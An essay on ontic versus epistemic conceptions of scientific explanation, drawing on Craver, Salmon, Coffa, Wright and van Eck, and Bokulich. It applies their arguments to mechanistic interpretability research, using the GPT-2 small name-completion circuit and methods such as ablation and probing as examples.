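# Ontic and Epistemic Conceptions of Explanation in Interpretability Research

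## What an interpretability study produces, and what "explanation" can refer to

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by their internal parts and computations. Its researchers call their results explanations, but philosophers of science disagree about what kind of thing an explanation is. On the ontic conception, an explanation is the structure in the world responsible for the behaviour, which for a neural network would be some part of its inner workings. On the epistemic conception, an explanation is a representation, such as an argument, a text or a diagram, that makes the behaviour intelligible to someone. Both camps call the behaviour or fact to be explained the explanandum.

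### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, adjusting them in small steps over large quantities of data until the outputs come close to the desired ones. After training, the weights stay fixed. The intermediate numbers the calculation produces are called activations, and they change with every input. The calculation runs through a series of layers, each of which computes new activations from those of the previous layer. A neuron is a single position in a layer and holds one activation.

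Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and give a score to every token that might come next. Most of them are transformers, a design in which each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text: a head computes how much weight to give each token so far, then copies over a transformed mixture of the activations it finds there. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the total after layer $\ell$ is

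$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the total once the attention heads have added their share. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Since the whole thing is a sum, a researcher can ask what any one head put into it. Draw every component as a node and every flow of numbers between components as an arrow, and the result is the network's computational graph.

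*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers know every weight in a model, can compute its output for any input, and can intervene anywhere in the calculation as precisely as they like. The paper compares this to a physicist who could see and move each particle at will. Researchers still don't understand the model, because they can't tell from a list of billions of multiplications why it wrote one word and not another.

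So researchers look for larger or more meaningful units. A feature is a variable that the network represents and uses. Sometimes it matches a single neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore also treat the activations at some point in the network as coordinates in a high-dimensional space, and look for directions in that space that correspond to a single concept. They often find these directions with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts the presence of a concept and matters causally to its expression. Researchers also use the word more loosely. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means a neuron or direction inside the model and sometimes a property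 of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example, found in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Three steps are enough to do the task: find all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred before, others steer attention away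 from the repeated name, and a last group, the Name Mover Heads, copies the remaining name to the output.

Much of the evidence for a circuit comes from ablation, which means replacing a component's activation and measuring how the output changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts an early case, in which Michel and colleagues tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT by removing them and found that most contributed little to performance. The results of ablation depend on the replacement value. Later components may rely on a head's usual output as a baseline, and Wang and colleagues found that setting heads to zero gave noisy results. They instead used averages over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. Such an average removes information about which name a head is passing along but preserves the fact that it is passing along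 a name. Both zeros and averages can still put the network in a state that no real input would produce. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which applies the same methods to a network of a different design, describes the common alternative of running the model on an altered prompt, saving the component's activation, and inserting it into a run on the original prompt.

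In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add two candidates to neurons, features and circuits: the geometry of activity across many units and the path that activity takes over time. They also warn against treating whatever a method finds as a mechanism. For philosophers of science, a mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organized so that together they produce a phenomenon, and a neuron with a readable label may or may not belong to one.

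### Which of these is the explanation?

When Wang and colleagues finished their study, four things existed. The first was GPT-2 small, in which the circuit's 26 heads worked as they had before the study. The second was a set of experimental results. In one test, for example, a name put through the Name Mover Heads was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The third was the paper, which contained the three-step algorithm and a diagram of the circuit. The fourth was what the authors and their readers now understood about how the model picks a name.

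The paper uses "explanation" for more than one of them. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues write that their explanation "encompasses 26 attention heads", which makes it sound like a piece of the network. Two sentences later they "evaluate the reliability of our explanation", which makes sense only if the explanation is an account of the network, because attention heads are not claims that could be right or wrong.

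Other writers choose one conception, at least in their stated definitions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines a mechanistic explanation as a description of internal variables and causal pathways, and requires among other things that it predict new examples. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides the work into two phases: finding the responsible part of the computational graph, then assigning human-interpretable explanations to its components. On this account, the circuit is what gets explained. But the word "circuit" is not used consistently either. Wang and colleagues define it as a subgraph that is responsible for a behaviour, which sounds like machinery, while Barez and colleagues reserve "mechanism" for the organization inside the network and say that a circuit can serve as a description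 of it. A network is easier to confuse with its description than a living nerve cell is with a drawing, because the network is already a calculation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) remarks that the community does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

### Four uses of "explain"

In *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver (2014) sorts out what "explanation" can refer to by comparing four sentences of the form "X explains the action potential", the brief electrical pulse by which a nerve cell signals. In the first, X is a speaker, a neuroscience teacher named Jon. In the second, X is a state of the world, the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane. In the third, X is the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations from 1952 that describe the membrane's voltage, which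 counts as a text in a broad sense that covers diagrams and equations. In the fourth, X is something in a mind, Jon's mental representation of the mechanism. Craver admits that the fourth sentence is strained, since people would normally say that Jon understands the action potential.

He tests whether these are really different uses by joining their subjects in one sentence. "Jon and the flow of ions explain the action potential" is a bad sentence on either reading of the verb, because ions do not inform an audience and Jon does not produce the pulse. "Jon, Hodgkin and Huxley explained the action potential to the class" is fine because all three are speakers. A sentence that joins Jon's lecture to the Hodgkin–Huxley model is also fine, because both are texts. But "ionic fluxes and the Hodgkin–Huxley model explain the action potential" fails, because the model's equations describe pulses but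 do not cause them.

The example carries over easily to GPT-2 small. We can say that a researcher at a conference explains why the model writes "Mary", that the Name Mover Heads and the heads that feed them explain it, and that the diagram in the paper explains it. A reader who has worked through the paper might also say "my grasp of it explains it", which is as strained as Craver's version and for the same reason. "The researcher and the Name Mover Heads explain the output" is a muddle. "The diagram and the heads explain the output" is the same muddle but sounds more natural, probably because the diagram consists of boxes with the heads' names on them. Ablation shows the difference, because replacing the heads' activations can change the output, while the model still writes "Mary" if the diagram is deleted.

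The uses also differ in how an explanation can fail. Jon might teach his class, clearly and memorably, that black holes inside the cell produce action potentials. He might also give a flawless lecture that his students don't understand, or that they miss because they are thinking about the weekend. Someone presenting a circuit can fail in all of these ways, but the ions and attention heads themselves cannot, because they don't communicate anything.

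For Craver, the important distinction is between the ions and everything else on the list. Speakers, texts and mental representations all presuppose creatures that can represent and interpret things, whereas ions would cross membranes even without such creatures. But Craver himself mentions in a footnote that the German verb *erklären* contains the idea of making clear and lacks the ambiguity of the English word, so a theory of explanation should not rest on English usage alone.

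### The two conceptions

The ontic conception treats the sentence about the ions as basic. An explanation is the structure in the world responsible for the explanandum, usually a mechanism, though Craver allows for others, such as laws or statistical relations. Wesley Salmon, who did most to develop the view, wrote in 1989 that explanations of nonhuman facts "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them". Only a report of such a structure can be true or false, and the standard for the report, the ontic norm, is whether it matches the real causes and parts. On this view, the explanation of "Mary" in GPT-2 small is the heads at work, and the paper by Wang and colleagues is a more or less accurate report of it.

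On the epistemic conception, explanations are representations, such as sentences, equations, causal graphs or mental models. Wright and van Eck (2018) defend this conception in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*. They describe explanations as complexes of representations of things in the physical world, aimed at increasing knowledge about those things. On this view, the heads in GPT-2 small produce the output, and the algorithm and diagram explain it. A natural standard for such explanations is the epistemic norm, that an audience can grasp the description and use it, though versions of the view differ over how much the audience's understanding matters. Abel Peña and Cory Wright, introducing a special issue of Philosophical Problems in Science (2023), borrow Alisa Bokulich's distinction between conceptions of what explanations are and accounts of how they work.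 Any version of the epistemic conception can therefore still require a good explanation to cite the actual causes.

Interpretability researchers who use these terms do not always use them as philosophers do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that are, among other things, ontic and falsifiable. In Craver's usage no explanation can be both, because ontic explanations are not statements and only statements can turn out false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe epistemic explanations as ones that may give useful rules of thumb without being well supported by reality. Wright and van Eck set a much stricter standard, since they hold explanations to the norms of knowledge.

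### Why the difference is more than verbal

Wright and van Eck object to simply giving the two senses separate names. They argue that the ontic and epistemic conceptions give contradictory answers to the same question, what an explanation is. At least two things depend on which conception we choose.

One difference between the two conceptions is whether an explanation can exist before anyone finds it. Craver thinks it natural to say that the world contains undiscovered phenomena that have explanations, and that science aims to discover explanations. GPT-2 small was completing sentences about Mary and John before Wang and colleagues studied it. According to the ontic conception, the explanation already existed and they discovered it. According to the epistemic conception, there was a mechanism but no explanation until somebody constructed one. Craver reports a reply from Ken Aizawa that softens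 this contrast a little. Aizawa suggests that a representational theory can tie explanation to what a person could rationally have expected, whether or not anybody did expect it. An explanation nobody has written down could then count as existing, roughly as a theorem can have a proof that nobody has found.

The other question is whether an explanation that nobody can follow still counts as one. Craver holds that it does. Some mechanisms have too many interacting parts for one person to take in, but in Craver's view "the explanations exist even if our brains cannot represent them". Neural networks may be a case of this, since Barez and colleagues cite work suggesting that some meaningful computations inside a model may have no faithful description in human language.

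A printout of all the weights fails the standards of both views. It fails the epistemic norm because nobody can use it, and it fails Craver's requirement that a description include all and only the relevant factors, because most of it is irrelevant to any one behaviour. The two views would give different results for a circuit with ten thousand components, all of them relevant. On the ontic view, researchers who mapped it correctly would have found the explanation and would still have to teach it to others, while on an epistemic view that requires intelligibility, they would have accurate data about the mechanism but not yet an explanation.

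None of this shows which conception is right. Wright and van Eck accept that "explanation" is ambiguous and that people say things like "the drop in temperature explains the burst pipes", but they regard such sentences as shorthand. People also say that a key opens a door, although it does so only when someone turns it, and they argue that a cause likewise explains something only when someone cites it. If they are right, Craver's four sentences show what speakers can mean by the word but not what an explanation is. To settle that, he needs a reason that does not depend on how people talk, and he looks for it in what separates good explanations from bad ones.

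## The ontic view, on which the mechanism itself explains

Others had looked for such a reason before Craver. In the early 1970s, the leading theory of explanation was Carl Hempel's, which held that an explanation is an argument showing that people should have expected the explanandum. J. Alberto Coffa, whom philosophers often credit with the ontic conception, thought Hempel had made his definition of statistical explanation depend on scientists' ignorance.

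### Coffa's objection to explanation relative to knowledge

Coffa (1974), in *Hempel's Ambiguity*, uses the example of Jones, who is both a Texan and a philosopher. Suppose that most Texans are millionaires and most philosophers are not. We can argue that Jones is probably a millionaire because he is a Texan, or that he probably isn't because he is a philosopher. Both arguments have true premises, so each seems to explain its conclusion, but the conclusions contradict each other. Hempel's remedy was, roughly, to place Jones in the most specific group we know he belongs to, in this case Texan philosophers.

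Coffa replied that the remedy works only because we know so little about Jones. Perhaps he was born when a mandarin in China sneezed. The share of millionaires among Texan philosophers born at such moments may well differ from the share among all Texan philosophers, so we could lose our explanation by learning this about Jones. Coffa says that God, who "knows too much", would find no explanations of this kind.

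Hempel accepted that statistical explanations exist only relative to what people know. Salmon (1974), in *Comments on 'Hempel's Ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, shows why this is strange. Someone who sees a movement in the bushes, hears the right call and then looks through binoculars may have good evidence for a cactus wren. The idea of such evidence makes sense because cactus wrens exist. But if no statistical explanation is ever true independently of what anyone knows, it is unclear what the evidence for one is evidence of.

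For explanations that rest on exceptionless laws, Coffa could say that an argument is explanatory because its premises identify features of the world that are "nomically responsible" for the event, meaning responsible by a law of nature. He saw no comparable answer for explanations relative to knowledge. One could reply that scientists call these arguments explanations and that nobody else is entitled to judge. Coffa answered that calling an argument an explanation doesn't make it one, just as the dog in Lincoln's riddle still has four legs if we call its tail a leg.

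Coffa also borrows a case from Michael Scriven in which an atom bomb falls on a bridge, but 1,000 kilograms of dynamite bring the bridge down a fraction of a second before the bomb explodes. The bomb would have destroyed the bridge anyway, so the dynamite makes no difference to the probability of the bridge being destroyed, even though it was the dynamite that destroyed it. He concludes that statistics are evidence of what is responsible for an event, and that a theory of explanation should refer to whatever is responsible rather than to the evidence for it.

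In the 1974 paper, explanations are still arguments, and the facts they cite make them explanatory. The paper does not go as far as saying that the dynamite itself is the explanation. Wright and van Eck point out that Coffa wrote very little about the ontic conception itself, and that most of what philosophers attribute to him comes from Salmon's accounts of his views.

### Salmon's three conceptions

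*Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (Salmon 1984) distinguishes three conceptions of explanation. On the modal conception, we explain an event by showing that it had to happen. On the epistemic conception, in the version Salmon took from Hempel, we explain it by showing that it was to be expected. On the ontic conception, we explain it by fitting it into the patterns of the objective world, which for Salmon are mostly causal.

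If every event follows strictly from earlier ones, the three conceptions are hard to tell apart, because anyone who knew the laws and the circumstances would also expect whatever had to happen. They are easier to distinguish when chance is involved. Suppose an atom decays during a minute in which its decay was unlikely. The decay has no explanation on the modal conception, because it did not have to happen, or on Hempel's theory, because it was not to be expected. On the ontic conception, physicists can explain it with the statistical law that governs such decays, because an explanation only has to get the objective probability right, whether it is high or low. Salmon regarded the modal conception as out of date because physics strongly suggests that some events are undetermined.

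The conceptions also differ on prediction. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, his 1989 history of the subject, Salmon returns to the well-known example of a falling barometer, which is a good basis for predicting a storm but does not explain the storm because it does not directly cause it. Salmon describes explaining as a way "to open the black boxes nature presents to us".

The statement that explanations exist whether or not anyone describes them also comes from the 1989 history. Salmon was reporting Coffa's position and wrote "in his view", which Craver's quotation changes to "in this [ontic] view". The change matters little, since Salmon says in the same chapter that he shares the ontic conception. But Salmon's wording is less consistent than the quotation suggests, because he also writes that we explain events by providing information about patterns in the world, and providing information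 is something that people and texts do.

Salmon reports a test from Coffa's dissertation for judging theories of explanation. Instrumentalists hold that scientific theories are tools for prediction and give no insight into hidden causes. According to Coffa, if an instrumentalist can accept a theory of explanation and agree that science contains explanations as that theory defines them, the theory has missed what explanation is. Hempel's theory fails this test because it allows a law relating the pressure, temperature and volume of a gas to explain a change in pressure without any mention of molecules, and an instrumentalist can use that law.

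### Craver's case

According to Craver, a theory of explanation should distinguish explanation from other scientific achievements, such as prediction and measurement, and provide criteria for when an explanation succeeds. He argues that nobody can do either by studying only the form of thoughts or explanatory texts.

He begins with sentences about explanations that nobody has found or could ever understand. He considers such sentences awkward or even nonsensical unless explanations are structures in the world. He adds that some known phenomena "nonetheless have explanations" even though nobody can explain them yet. Engineers talk this way too. If a language model did a sum correctly in English and got the same sum wrong in French, they would probably say there was an explanation and start looking for it before anyone had a hypothesis.

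Craver gives more weight to a one-way dependence. A lecture, a diagram or a mental model is adequate partly because it matches what produces the phenomenon, such as the ions in a nerve cell, which don't have to match it in return. When Jon teaches that black holes in the cell produce action potentials, Craver allows that he has explained his model to the students but denies that he has explained the action potential. The students have only an illusion of understanding, even if they do well in the exam.

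So it matters whether a model describes how something might work or how it actually works. Emotional stress might have caused gastric ulcers, as doctors once believed, but the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* does. One could build an elegant model around the wrong cause, predict various things with it and feel enlightened. There would still be a further fact about whether the model's explanation was the real one. (Craver does not demand that every detail be true, since good models often simplify on purpose.)

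The name-completion task in GPT-2 small allows a similar contrast. In the sentence about the drink, a system could reach "Mary" by discarding the repeated name, or by working out the grammar and discarding the giver. Both procedures give the right answer on sentences like this one, and a textbook could describe either clearly. The heads that respond to repetition are evidence that the model uses the first.

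### Four ways an accurate model can fail to explain

Craver argues that a model can be accurate and still not explain, and he describes four ways this happens.

A model can describe a phenomenon accurately without explaining it. Snell's law, for example, gives how much light bends when it passes from one medium into another, without explaining why it bends. Craver makes the same complaint about part of the Hodgkin–Huxley model. Its equations describe very accurately how readily the membrane lets sodium and potassium through at different voltages, but they don't explain how the membrane does this, as Hodgkin and Huxley themselves said. Scientists explained it later, when they discovered channels through the membrane that open and close with the voltage. Craver therefore thinks that people who say the Hodgkin–Huxley model explains the action potential give at least part of it too much credit.

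Suppose a researcher measures how GPT-2 small's preference for "Mary" over "John" weakens as more words separate the two clauses, and fits a curve to the results. The curve might hold for thousands of new sentences. It would summarize the behaviour that needs explaining without referring to any part of the network.

Something can predict a phenomenon without explaining it. Craver imagines a neuron C that drives two others, A and B, which don't influence each other. B's activity is a good guide to A's, but C explains both. Prediction can also run from effect to cause. When brain scanners detect changes in blood oxygen, researchers infer that nearby neurons were active, but the neurons' activity explains the changes, not the reverse. The national anthem also reliably comes before a ball game without explaining why the game starts.

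A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read some property off a network's activations, can fail in the same way. Suppose a probe on a single attention head predicts with high accuracy whether the model will write "Mary". An earlier component may drive both the head and the output, as with neuron B, while the head itself has no effect on the output. The probe's predictions would then be correct, even though replacing the head's activation would not change what the model writes.

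Salmon had a statistical test for such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* states it for the barometer, where $B$ is the falling reading, $P$ the drop in atmospheric pressure and $S$ the storm:

$$p(S \mid B) > p(S) \qquad \text{but} \qquad p(S \mid P \,\&\, B) = p(S \mid P)$$

The barometer reading is evidence of a storm, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the pressure. Philosophers say the pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm. The barometer does not screen off the pressure, because knowing the pressure still helps someone who has seen the reading predict the storm.

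The screening-off test is less helpful in a neural network. All the activations in an early layer together normally determine the rest of the calculation, so once we know them, no later component can add information about the output. The early layer therefore screens off a later attention head whether that head has no effect on the output or is entirely responsible for it. Researchers have to change the head and see what happens, which fits Coffa's view that statistics are only evidence of what is responsible.

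A model may be a sketch with gaps. For example, someone might say that memory consists of encoding, storage and retrieval without knowing how or where the brain does these things. The account may be true, but it is shallow. Craver places models on a scale from bare descriptions through sketches to complete accounts of a mechanism. Complete accounts are rare, partly because too much detail about one case makes it hard to generalize. As scientists fill in the gaps, a model becomes deeper, and they can answer more questions about how the phenomenon would change if the parts were different.

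The three-step algorithm for the name task would be a sketch if researchers did not know which components carried out each step. They could not work out what to ablate from the step "Discard any name that occurs twice" alone. Assigning the steps to 26 heads supplies much of the missing detail, though one could still ask how a particular head's weights let it detect a repetition.

An explanation can fail by including irrelevant factors. People with yellow fingers often get lung cancer, but an account that listed a patient's yellow fingers among the causes of her cancer would be badly flawed. Philosophers raised this problem for Hempel's theory using the case of men who take birth control pills and don't become pregnant. It is generally true that men who take the pills don't get pregnant, and the form of the argument doesn't exclude this irrelevant fact, since a valid argument stays valid when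 a true premise is added. For this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon held that irrelevancies are fatal to explanations even though they are harmless to arguments.

Suppose someone adds a 27th head to the circuit for the name task, one that has no effect on the behaviour. The larger circuit still reproduces the model's outputs, so both versions would score the same on a test that compares only outputs. The diagram also describes heads and connections that really exist. But it wrongly presents the extra head as part of what produces the behaviour.

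Craver argues that these failures have something in common, which is that an equation that only describes a system can look exactly like one that explains it. The two differ in what they are about, since the first covers the behaviour of the whole system and the second covers the parts that produce it. He concludes that a theory of explanation that ignores what representations are about cannot be repaired by changing their format from logical arguments to diagrams or mental models. The argument is convincing on this point, and the network examples support it, but it is less clear how much of the ontic conception follows.

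### A strong claim and a weak one

Craver holds that representations convey explanatory information "when and only when they describe the ontic explanations" of a phenomenon. This combines a weak claim, that a description explains only if it represents the right structures in the world, with a strong claim, that those structures are themselves the explanation and the description merely reports it.

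The four failures support the weak claim. If we replace "ontic explanations" with "mechanisms" in Craver's sentence, the curve, the probe, the sketch and the padded circuit still fall short for the same reasons. Similarly, a map is good partly because it matches the coastline, but that is no reason to call the coastline a map. Wright and van Eck consider the weak claim part of the epistemic conception, so in their view anyone who retreats to it has conceded the debate.

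Craver accepts an odd consequence of the strong claim. Since only reports of a mechanism can be right or wrong, explanations in his sense are never good or bad. "They just are", he writes. His original task of separating good explanations from bad therefore turns out to concern texts and models. Peña and Wright, in Philosophical Problems in Science, object to the order of such reasoning because we have to know what explanations are before we can sort the good ones from the bad. Craver starts from the sorting and infers what explanations are. That can be reasonable, but here the sorting comes out the same whether explanations are mechanisms or representations of them.

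Even the weak claim has little content until someone specifies which structures are the right ones. Craver usually writes about causes and mechanisms, but his list of possible ontic structures also includes attractors (states towards which a system tends to settle), symmetries, norms and reasons. A researcher who explained a network's behaviour by a symmetry in its task, without identifying any attention heads, could therefore still be offering an ontic explanation. The list also includes relations of statistical relevance, which is a problem because the barometer is statistically relevant to the storm but doesn't explain it. Craver's answer is that philosophers should be arguing about which structures explain. Until they settle this, researchers who accept the ontic view won't always know which structures in the world to look for.

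He also postpones questions about teaching and readability. He grants that how to draw a diagram, organize a lecture or build a usable model are real questions that can't be settled by looking at the structures themselves, but he considers them "downstream" of the question of what explains what. That order suits a physiologist who finds an ion channel and then has to describe it to students. Interpretability researchers can't always follow it, because they often choose what to look for, such as a direction that stands for a single concept, partly so that people can read the result.

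### What ordinary usage can support

Since the failures don't establish the strong claim, more depends on Craver's sentences about undiscovered explanations and phenomena beyond our understanding. They show that people can use "explanation" for something in the world. But someone who accepts only the weak claim can paraphrase them. "This behaviour has an explanation that nobody has found" becomes "something produces this behaviour, and an accurate description of it would explain the behaviour". "Science aims to discover explanations" becomes "science aims to discover mechanisms and explain things by describing them". The paraphrases are clumsier, but they keep what the speaker wanted to say about the world. A defender of the strong claim can likewise paraphrase "a good explanation" as "a good report of the explanation". If each side can paraphrase the other's sentences this way, the sentences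 don't favour either side.

Craver says that his theory doesn't have to respect people's judgments about what counts as an explanation, because people accept many things as explanations that they should reject. Coffa made the same point with the dog's tail. This protects the ontic view from the objection that most people want explanations to be understandable, but it also means that Craver can't get much support for the strong claim from usage.

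If usage does count, some of it goes against Craver. Waskan, Harmon and colleagues (2014), in *Explanatory anti-psychologism overturned by lay and scientific case classifications*, tested the common assumption that people would call a hugely complex description or computer simulation an explanation even if nobody could follow it. Across several experiments, both lay people and scientists required an explanation to make its subject intelligible. This result bears most directly on texts and simulations, and Craver could reply that the mechanism is the explanation even when no description of it helps anyone. But he can no longer assume that ordinary or scientific usage supports him about phenomena too complex to understand.

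To get from usage to the strong claim, Craver would have to show that the ontic sense is basic and that the others derive from it. Wright (2012), in *Mechanistic explanation without the ontic conception*, finds the same inference from usage throughout Salmon's defence of the view, and doubts that the word "explanation" even has an ontic sense. Good explanatory texts depend on facts about the world, but this doesn't show that the ontic sense is basic, just as a map's dependence on a coastline doesn't make the coastline a map. Wright notes that Salmon himself suggested at one point in his 1984 book that the choice between the two senses might come down to preference or linguistic habit.

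## The epistemic view, on which representations explain

Defenders of the epistemic conception agree that explanations are representations but disagree about what kind. Hempel took them to be sentences arranged as an argument. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), take them to be models of mechanisms, which can be diagrams or simulations as well as texts. Coffa and Salmon aimed most of their objections at Hempel, so someone could accept all of those objections and still hold that explanations are representations.

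### From arguments to models

One of Hempel's early examples is a car radiator that bursts overnight. To explain this, he would write down the conditions: the radiator was full of water, the lid was tight, nobody had added antifreeze, and the temperature fell well below freezing. He would add laws, such as that water expands when it freezes. If the list is complete, the sentence "the radiator burst" follows logically:

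$$L_1, \ldots, L_m,\ C_1, \ldots, C_n \ \vdash\ E$$

Here the $L$s state laws, the $C$s state conditions, $E$ states what happened, and $\vdash$ means that the premises before it entail the conclusion after it. If the laws are statistical, the premises only make $E$ probable. On this theory, even the explanandum is a sentence. Wright and van Eck quote Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who in 1948 defined the explanandum as the sentence describing the phenomenon, "not that phenomenon itself".

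Georg Henrik von Wright retold the radiator example in 1971. He cited Hempel but dropped Hempel's references to statements, so in his version the full tank and the cold night themselves explained the burst. Salmon then used much the same example, with burst pipes, to support the ontic view. Wright and van Eck wonder whether the ontic conception began with careless editing, though they accept that this would be no argument against it.

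Bechtel and Abrahamsen argue that explanations in the life sciences often look quite different from Hempel's, because biologists explain a phenomenon by presenting a model of the mechanism responsible for it. They may draw the parts and trace how each affects the next, or run a simulation when there are too many interactions to follow in their heads. In later work, Bechtel wrote that such a simulation tests whether the proposed mechanism would produce the phenomenon, and does not have to derive the phenomenon from laws.

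The account of name completion in GPT-2 small fits this description well. A reader can use the circuit diagram to follow the names in a sentence about Mary and John from one group of heads to the next. The reader simulates the mechanism without using any law of nature.

This version also avoids several counterexamples to Hempel's theory. A model of the mechanism that produces storms would leave out the barometer, and a model of why men don't become pregnant would leave out birth control pills.

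Bechtel and Abrahamsen also use wrong explanations to argue against the ontic view, in a passage that Oleksowicz (2023) quotes at length in *Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation*. Doctors who blamed ulcers on stress appealed to a mechanism that was not at work in their patients. Since that mechanism was not in the stomach, what figured in their explanation must have been a representation. It would be odd if explanations were representations only when they were wrong.

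An ontic theorist can reply that a wrong explanation is not an explanation, just as a forged banknote is not money. Craver says this about the teacher who attributes action potentials to black holes. The reply is consistent, but it gives neither side an advantage. Craver also groups Hempel with Bechtel and Abrahamsen, as philosophers who think we explain a phenomenon by subsuming it under a general representation. This generality raises a harder problem for the ontic view.

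### Particular causes and general explanations

Ontic theorists usually illustrate their view with particular things that cause single events. Salmon imagined a detector that registers 99% of the photons that hit it and never clicks without one. He claimed that when it clicks, the photon explains the click. Craver explains a car accident by the ice on the road, the whiskey, the argument, the tears and the severed brake cables.

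Wright and van Eck point out that scientists rarely want explanations of particular events. A surgeon may find out what stopped one patient's heart, but the explanation of heart disease isn't in that patient's chest. A single proton collision may have produced a Higgs boson, but physicists generalized over collisions recorded between June 2012 and March 2013. They explain a whole class of events, the decays of Higgs bosons, by describing the kind of mechanism that gives matter its mass. Salmon himself conceded in 1975 that explanations of particular events seldom have scientific importance.

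But kinds and classes don't cause anything. As Wright and van Eck put it, "the class of hammering-events pounds no nails". They argue that if explanations are things in the world with causal powers, they are particular, and most of them hold no interest for science, whereas if explanations are general enough to interest scientists, they are abstract and so have no causal powers. They conclude that an ontic explanation can be ontic or explanatory but not both, and the title of their paper states this conclusion.

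A circuit raises the same question. When GPT-2 small writes "Mary" after one particular sentence, one particular set of activations is responsible. Wang and colleagues were describing something else, namely what happens across a whole class of such sentences. (Copies of a network are exactly alike, which hearts are not, so nobody has to worry about generalizing from one copy to another. Generalizing from one sentence to the next is a different matter.)

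Ontic theorists have several possible replies, some of which Wright and van Eck anticipate. One is to count kinds and other abstractions as part of the world. Wright and van Eck answer that abstraction is a mental process, so its products must be mental too. That conclusion does not seem to follow. A biologist who groups hearts by their number of chambers performs a mental act, but the hearts had those chambers before she grouped them.

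One could also appeal to general causes, such as smoking causing emphysema. Wright and van Eck reply that such claims only generalize over particular smokers and their lungs. But an ontic theorist could agree. The explanation of heart disease would then be many particular mechanisms that resemble each other, and the textbook diagram would describe them all.

*Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth* (Bokulich 2016) takes up an objection to this from Benjamin Sheredos. A general explanation covers a long list of cases and also includes some principle for extending it to new ones. It's unclear what thing in the world would correspond to that principle. One candidate is a universal, a property that many separate things literally share. But philosophers have argued for centuries about whether universals exist, and few people would want a theory of explanation to depend on the answer.

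The dilemma is therefore serious for anyone who says, as Craver does, that explanations are "full-bodied things", but less serious for a looser version of the ontic view. Hochstein (2023), in *Dimensions of explanation*, quotes a later paper by Craver and Mark Povich that extends the ontic view to "any natural regularity", including laws and statistical relations. A regularity can be general without being in anyone's mind. Wright and van Eck admit in a footnote that a version built on general causes or on facts might escape their argument, though its defenders would have to give up most of the examples that made the ontic view attractive.

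### The phenomenon as scientists represent it

Another of Wright and van Eck's arguments comes from David-Hillel Ruben. Suppose that a hurricane explains a loss of life, and that the hurricane is the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday. If explaining were a relation between the events themselves, it should follow that the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday explains the loss of life. Wright and van Eck think this is literally false. In contrast, it is true that the event reported on Tuesday caused the deaths, because whether one event causes another doesn't depend on how we refer to them.

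The best ontic reply is that the conclusion is true but unhelpful. Someone who hears it learns nothing about wind or flooding, but on this view that is a fault in the report. Few people have firm enough intuitions about the sentence to settle the matter. The example does show that whether scientists would accept something as an explanation depends heavily on how the cause is described. Bokulich, in *Representing and Explaining* (2018), extends this point to the description of the thing explained.

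She calls her view the eikonic conception, from the Greek word for an image or representation. In her account, scientists directly explain the "phenomenon-as-represented", meaning the phenomenon as it appears once they have decided which of its features to study, at what scale and in the terms of which theory. She uses "explanandum" only for this represented phenomenon and calls the thing in the world the "explanandum phenomenon".

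Bokulich illustrates her point with research on human aggression, a case she takes from Helen Longino, who compared several fields that study it. Some researchers treat aggression as a disposition and others as an episode, some as a trait of individuals and others as a variation within a population. Molecular behavioural geneticists measure genes but not family life or income, while researchers who study social environments do the reverse. Longino thinks that these approaches don't compete, because they answer different questions, and that nobody could merge them.

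Her other case is water, for which researchers have proposed hundreds of models. Some represent it as a continuous fluid, some as a quantum system, and many as molecules made of balls and sticks. Chemists use rigid ball-and-stick models to explain how water responds to an electric field, flexible ones to explain its vibrations, and probably need a third type for freezing and boiling. Saeed Izadi, Alexey Onufriev and a colleague built a rigid model with three point charges, positioned to best reproduce the overall distribution of charge even though this moved them off the atomic nuclei. When they compared models of this type on six properties of liquid water, those with charge distributions close to the quantum-mechanical values did poorly, which shows that making one part of a simplified model more realistic can make its results worse.

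This does not make the explanandum subjective, because a research community shares its conceptualization and, Bokulich insists, the world limits which conceptualizations are adequate. But we have to ask both whether an explanation accounts for the phenomenon as represented and whether that representation suits the question we started with. She thinks philosophers have neglected the second question.

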